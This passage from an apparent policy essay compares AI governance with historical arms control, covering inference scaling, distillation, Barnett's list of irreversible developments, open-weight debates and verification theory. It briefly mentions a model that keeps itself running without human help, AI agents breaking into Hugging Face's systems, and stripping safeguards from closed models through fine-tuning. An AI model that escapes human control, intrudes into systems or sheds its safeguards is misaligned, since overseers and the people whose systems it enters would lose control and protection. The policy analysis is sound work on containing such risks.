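Users can get better answers from a finished model by running it for longer. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Neither method changes the weights. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the compute thresholds in law count training compute but not inference. They therefore take no account of ability that a model gains after training.

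An individual could afford to run AISI's simulated network attack with any of four models. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A run of that length cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The same test suggests a limit to what longer runs can do. GLM-5.2 kept pace with one of the closed models up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan, but its remaining token budget didn't make up for the weakness. Barnett also acknowledges that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, perhaps only big clusters could supply it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

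In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves the developer some expensive trial and error. Keeping the stronger model's weights secret doesn't prevent this, because distillation needs only the answers, which the model's owner sells to customers.

Observers disagree about how much distillation has contributed to open models' progress. In September 2026 an advisory from three American security agencies set out an allegation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data taken from Claude Fable 5. Mozilla's report, according to Tom's Hardware, calls the claim "asserted, and unshown". The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that the model's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, but a developer that neglected those subjects might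 get the same results. The Decoder adds that American supporters of open models increasingly see distillation as legitimate. If distillation explains much of the open models' progress, slowing the closed developers would also slow the open ones.

### Barnett's closing window

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the proposal for a worldwide limit on training. Barnett asks whether governments could still impose such a limit if they later wanted one. The paper lists 15 developments that could prevent this and rates how hard each would be to undo. Political obstacles, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors, are rated mostly reversible. Barnett rates it difficult to track down chips after they have spread widely, or to concentrate the supply chain again when more countries can make them. The five developments rated almost impossible to reverse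 all concern knowledge or models: better training methods, new approaches to AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help.

The central argument is that restraint must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because nobody can prove afterwards that they have deleted it. Training produces many copies of the weights, spread over many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. A government that destroyed every copy could not convince a rival that it had. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference on any small cluster that could run the model. Ansari's work suggests that this would be difficult. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, 15 rest on technology that commercial providers already use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the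 model itself.

Barnett recommends that governments track existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. The paper doesn't ask for a halt now, but it advises acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

That is a good reason to take easy steps, such as recording who owns large numbers of chips, but a weaker reason for burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty would justify them at any time. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, but one of the measures is to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud companies. Universities and firms with confidential data might disagree that the costs are small.

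The paper's definition of a dangerous model is also a problem because it includes any model that people could modify to cause a catastrophe, or to help build another model that would. Barnett admits that nobody can tell before training a model what abilities it will have, so a government that applied the definition would have to forbid many harmless models.

### How far compute limits the copies

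People who expect chip controls to remain useful reply that the supply of chips still limits what anyone can do with a copied model. A group with 64 chips can run one large model for a modest number of users, while a company with 100,000 chips can run it for millions of users or run thousands of copies on one problem.

Computing power is scarce. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But each chip also produces more than it used to. According to Epoch's figures from November, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. The price of output as good as GPT-4's has fallen from about $20 per million tokens three years ago to about $0.40 today, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

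The limit helps more when a harm requires many copies of a model. Barnett worries about models that can do AI research, since they could find better training methods through inference alone. One copy on a rented server would probably add little to the work of thousands of human researchers, so a shortage of chips would be an obstacle. But one slow copy is enough for someone who needs a single set of instructions for making a poison.

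### Whether openness is safer

Others think restricting open-weight models would make matters worse. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions move risk elsewhere unless governments also offer a supervised alternative. People who can't get a model legally turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools, where nobody can see what they do. Restrictions would also fall hardest on poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so a downloaded model is the only kind many governments can control themselves.

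The point about poorer countries is well supported. The evidence that risk moves elsewhere is weaker, because Gomes relies largely on chip smuggling and on a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity managers knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden chatbots. Neither involves a government restricting model weights. Gomes also observes that customers can strip the safeguards from closed models if developers let them train the models further, so keeping weights private doesn't remove that danger.

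Open models can help defenders. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can. AISI, which warns about the risks, also uses open weights for some of its safety research.

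There is little sign so far of a surge in harm. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase, even though developers released several strong open-weight models around that time. But three months is a short period, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

Gomes would let model weights circulate and build the safeguards into chips, which could record large training runs and limit unapproved work. This case for open weights depends on some of the same unfinished chip mechanisms as the plans for a worldwide limit on training.

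## How the cases compare with AI

Training a leading AI model, running a copy of it and fitting a small model into a drone take very different amounts of hardware, so the table gives AI three rows. It also separates human cloning from gene editing, because more people want gene editing.

| Case | Scarce input? | Visible to outsiders? | Harmful use separable? | Demand from capable actors | Easy to copy? | Result of control |
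|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium for bombs | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by enrichment | Strong in some states | Designs yes, material no | Nine nuclear powers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Partly, through publications | Yes, by experiment | Strong, but waiting cost little | Yes | Pause of about two years |
| Human cloning | Eggs and surrogate mothers | Not before birth | Yes, at transfer to a womb | Weak | No | No proven clone |
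| Gene-edited babies | Only willing parents | Not before birth | Yes, at transfer to a womb | Weak in 2018, now growing | No | Three known children |
| Synthetic DNA | Partly | To the supplier | Partly, by sequence and customer | Unknown for misuse | Sequences yes | Most big suppliers screen |
| Blinding lasers | No | Use yes, storage no | Partly, by design | Weak | No | No known use since the ban |
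| Autonomous weapons | No | Hardly | Poorly | Strong | Software yes | No binding rules |
| Encryption software and printed guns | No | No | Encryption no, guns yes | Strong | Yes | Files spread anyway |
| **AI: training the largest models** | Yes | The site yes, its purpose no | Poorly, by total compute | Very strong | Chips no, finished model yes | Some delay, of unknown length |
| **AI: running copied models** | Partly | Hardly | No | Strong | Yes | Little |
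| **AI: small models in devices** | No | No | No | Strong | Yes | Almost none |

Some of these entries reduce a long dispute to a word or two. For example, nobody knows how many people would order dangerous DNA if every supplier filled every order.

Training the largest models is close to uranium in how scarce its inputs are and how easily it can be detected. Small models that run on devices are nearly the same as encryption software in these respects. Copied models fall in between, but they are becoming more like encryption software because any given ability needs less and less hardware.

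People often disagree about AI's barriers to entry, which depend on the activity. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) concludes that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, which is true of copied models and small ones.

### Demand and scarcity

One rule fits much of the table. Restraint held where capable actors had little demand for a technology, even when the equipment was common, as with cloning and blinding lasers. Where demand was strong, restraint held only if the technology needed a scarce input that outsiders could see, as with uranium. Governments have not contained encryption software or autonomous weapons, which were in strong demand and needed no such input.

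Uranium is the rule's only example of lasting control despite strong demand, and it supports the rule less clearly than it seems to. Scarcity stopped Libya, but not Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea. West Germany and Japan could have made bomb material but had less reason to want a bomb. So the small number of nuclear powers is partly a result of weak demand, and the controls mostly just delayed determined states with capable engineers.

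Other cases don't fit the rule either. In 1974, biologists badly wanted to continue their recombinant DNA experiments and had the materials, but they paused for about two years. This is an exception only if the rule covers short pauses, and the field was small enough that colleagues would have noticed a breach. Gene-edited babies are an exception of the opposite kind, because few scientists wanted to make them but one scientist did make them. Whether restraint failed there depends on how many breaches people can tolerate, and they may be able to tolerate fewer with a dangerous AI model.

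Chemical weapons are a harder exception to explain. Ordinary chemical plants could make them and armies had a use for them, yet most states gave them up, partly because they feared retaliation.

The history of battleships also suggests that control does not need a scarce input. In 1922 the great naval powers all wanted battleships and had plenty of steel, but they agreed in Washington to limit the number and tonnage of these ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but each navy could rely on its own intelligence services because a battleship under construction had heavy armour and large guns that no merchant ship carried. The limits lasted until Japan abandoned them in the mid-1930s.

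The rule therefore needs changing. Weak demand makes restraint easy for most actors, but one determined actor can still go ahead. When demand is strong, restraint requires that outsiders can see what is going on. It also requires either a scarce input that they can withhold or a small group of rivals who would all prefer a limit.

### The demand for AI

Developers want AI far more than armies wanted blinding lasers. The United States is estimated to have spent less than $1 billion in today's money on those lasers by 1995. The chips in a single AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, would cost about $6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100.

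Sales support the same conclusion. Chinese customers bought $2.4 billion of licensed Nvidia chips in one quarter of 2026, although these were not the newest chips. Smugglers have risked prison to supply more.

All this money is evidence of demand for useful AI, and hardly anyone spends it to help poisoners or lose control of a system. That offers little reassurance, because developers can't easily separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep their laser rangefinders, but money spent on AI that helps find new medicines also pays for the ability to make poisons.

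### What inspectors can tell apart

Rivals often fail to agree on an arms limit even when both want one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, look for the explanation in the technology itself. An arms control agreement must let each side detect cheating without revealing secrets that would help it in a war or in business. How hard this is depends on two properties of the technology.

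**Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's physical features, how manufacturers develop it, how armies deploy it, and how long it would take to convert a civilian version to military use. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely.

**Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes close inspection risky. An inspector who enters a drone factory to look for one banned model can also learn about many others, trade secrets, and how many drones the country could produce in wartime.

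Together the two properties give four combinations.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few or limited inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about the army. States could accept intrusive inspections because the inspectors would learn little about anything other than nuclear technology.

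### The evidence from missiles and satellites

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since about 1760. When a technology's properties changed over time, they split it into separate cases, which gave them 29 in total. Five were in the dead zone, and the only major agreement in any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system.

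The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

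Satellites changed in the other direction. Early ones did a few specialised jobs, and American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections there. During the 1970s satellites became useful to much of the economy and the armed forces, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. At one point the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon.

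In June 1979 the same two governments signed a missile treaty while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. Hostility between them can't easily explain that difference. But they may have wanted a missile treaty more, and the theory leaves out such motives by design.

Some of the other results are weaker. Vaynman and Volpe treat laser weapons as easy to distinguish, although an army's rangefinder can also blind people. They also count the ban on blinding lasers as strong support because states relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. But the lack of inspections might equally mean that governments cared too little about the weapon to pay for them.

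### AI in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, so an inspector would have to examine how they work to tell them apart. Because AI is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy, that examination could also reveal a lot of other information about them.

A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) calls proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. Checking a large general-purpose model could reveal its algorithms, its training data and its users' plans for it.

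Their alternative is an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable. They might give it separate hardware, special safety procedures or a watermark that others could verify. Companies would join to win government contracts, keep access to large markets and get help with compliance costs. The example of missiles offers some support for this plan, because decisions about where to put them helped make them recognisable. But a silo is hard to hide, whereas a government that wanted to conceal a military AI system could leave out the watermark. The plan also does little about a civilian model that is dangerous in itself.

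The theory is less discouraging for limits on the size of training runs. An inspector enforcing such a limit has to measure how much computation a run uses, but doesn't need to know whether the run is military or civilian, because the limit applies to both. This removes much of the problem of telling the two apart, though not the problem of secrets.

Their test provides little direct evidence about chips because it covers only weapons and the vehicles or systems that carry them, not parts or production equipment. In an appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put both in the dead zone. They exclude such technologies partly because states have had little reason to limit them, so counting the lack of agreements as support would make the theory look stronger than it is.

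The appendix describes one attempt to inspect general-purpose production equipment. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to distinguish machinery for making weapons from machinery for civilian use. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm disguised its artillery production as railway work. Inspectors had to keep returning, often without warning. Germany put up with this because it had lost the war, and neither the United States nor China is in that position.

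In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the theory to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let monitors check them. A big training cluster is as visible as a missile silo, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the army at once. Monitors who checked its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly a country can gather computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

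Better monitoring technology might not solve this. AI that detects a hidden training run can also extract more secrets from the records a country hands over, including those it handed over years earlier. A government worried about this would release less, its rival would have more doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement would use those doubts to demand closer inspection. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

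Daley's remedy is monitoring that reports compliance and as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected country check the data collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. Daley doesn't assume that the two governments want an agreement. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

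### Too few cases, chosen afterwards

Eight earlier cases are too few to establish a rule. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, so at least 24 have no example. Other rules fit the table about as well as the one about demand and scarcity. For example, control has lasted where people could not easily copy the dangerous thing (uranium, cloning, blinding lasers) and has done badly where they could (encryption software, printed guns). Under that rule, control of AI would depend less on how badly developers want it and more on whether they keep their model weights secret.

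The cases are also not a random sample. People keep returning to examples with dramatic results, such as uranium and encryption, and Hatz found 43 works on the nuclear comparison alone. About half the controls in this list held, which probably overstates the usual chances of success, since *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes arms control as the exception when states compete over weapons. The cases also influenced one another. Paul Berg, who helped to organise the 1974 pause, signed a call in 2019 for a moratorium on gene-edited babies.

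Knowing the outcome can also distort the answers. Demand for blinding lasers is more fairly measured with evidence from before the decision to give them up, such as the army's plan to buy about 2,500 laser units, which shows modest but real demand. It would be circular to infer weak demand from armies giving up the lasers and then use weak demand to explain the ban.

A longer list of cases only partly helps. Scharre and Lamberth include failures as well as successes, but a list of attempts at control leaves out weapons that nobody tried to control. Vaynman and Volpe avoid that problem by including every technology that meets their definition. But they include only weapons that states have put into operational use, which leaves out those abandoned earlier. Such restraint is easy to overlook because it leaves no army unit or industry behind.

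### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to recover some of these forgotten cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. People who want to slow AI cite such cases against the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. One sound example refutes that claim, but estimating how often people hold back would also require counting the temptations they gave in to, which are far more numerous.

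AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three cases that the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
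| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards take the blame for harm in trials, but not for harm from delay |

Demand for geoengineering from any one actor may be quite weak, even though the possible gain is enormous. The gain would be spread across the world, while whoever did it would bear the cost and the blame. No company stands to collect trillions of dollars a year for cooling the planet, whereas AI companies can charge their customers. Geoengineering therefore may not contradict the rule about demand and scarcity, even though no scarce input has held it back.

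The vaccine trials fit the project's definition poorly. If ethics boards refuse trials to avoid blame, they are protecting themselves as well as volunteers. Nuclear power fits better, but only some countries gave it up. If France builds a nuclear power station, that doesn't undo Germany's decision to close its own, but one country releasing a dangerous AI model could undo every other country's restraint.

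AI Impacts also lists about a dozen plausible cases that it has not investigated. Some look doubtful, since airships lost their passengers to aeroplanes and manufacturers found substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The group's idea of restraint is also broad. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) includes actors who merely hesitated or proceeded with caution. By that standard, an AI company that delays a model for a month of safety tests and then releases it has resisted temptation.
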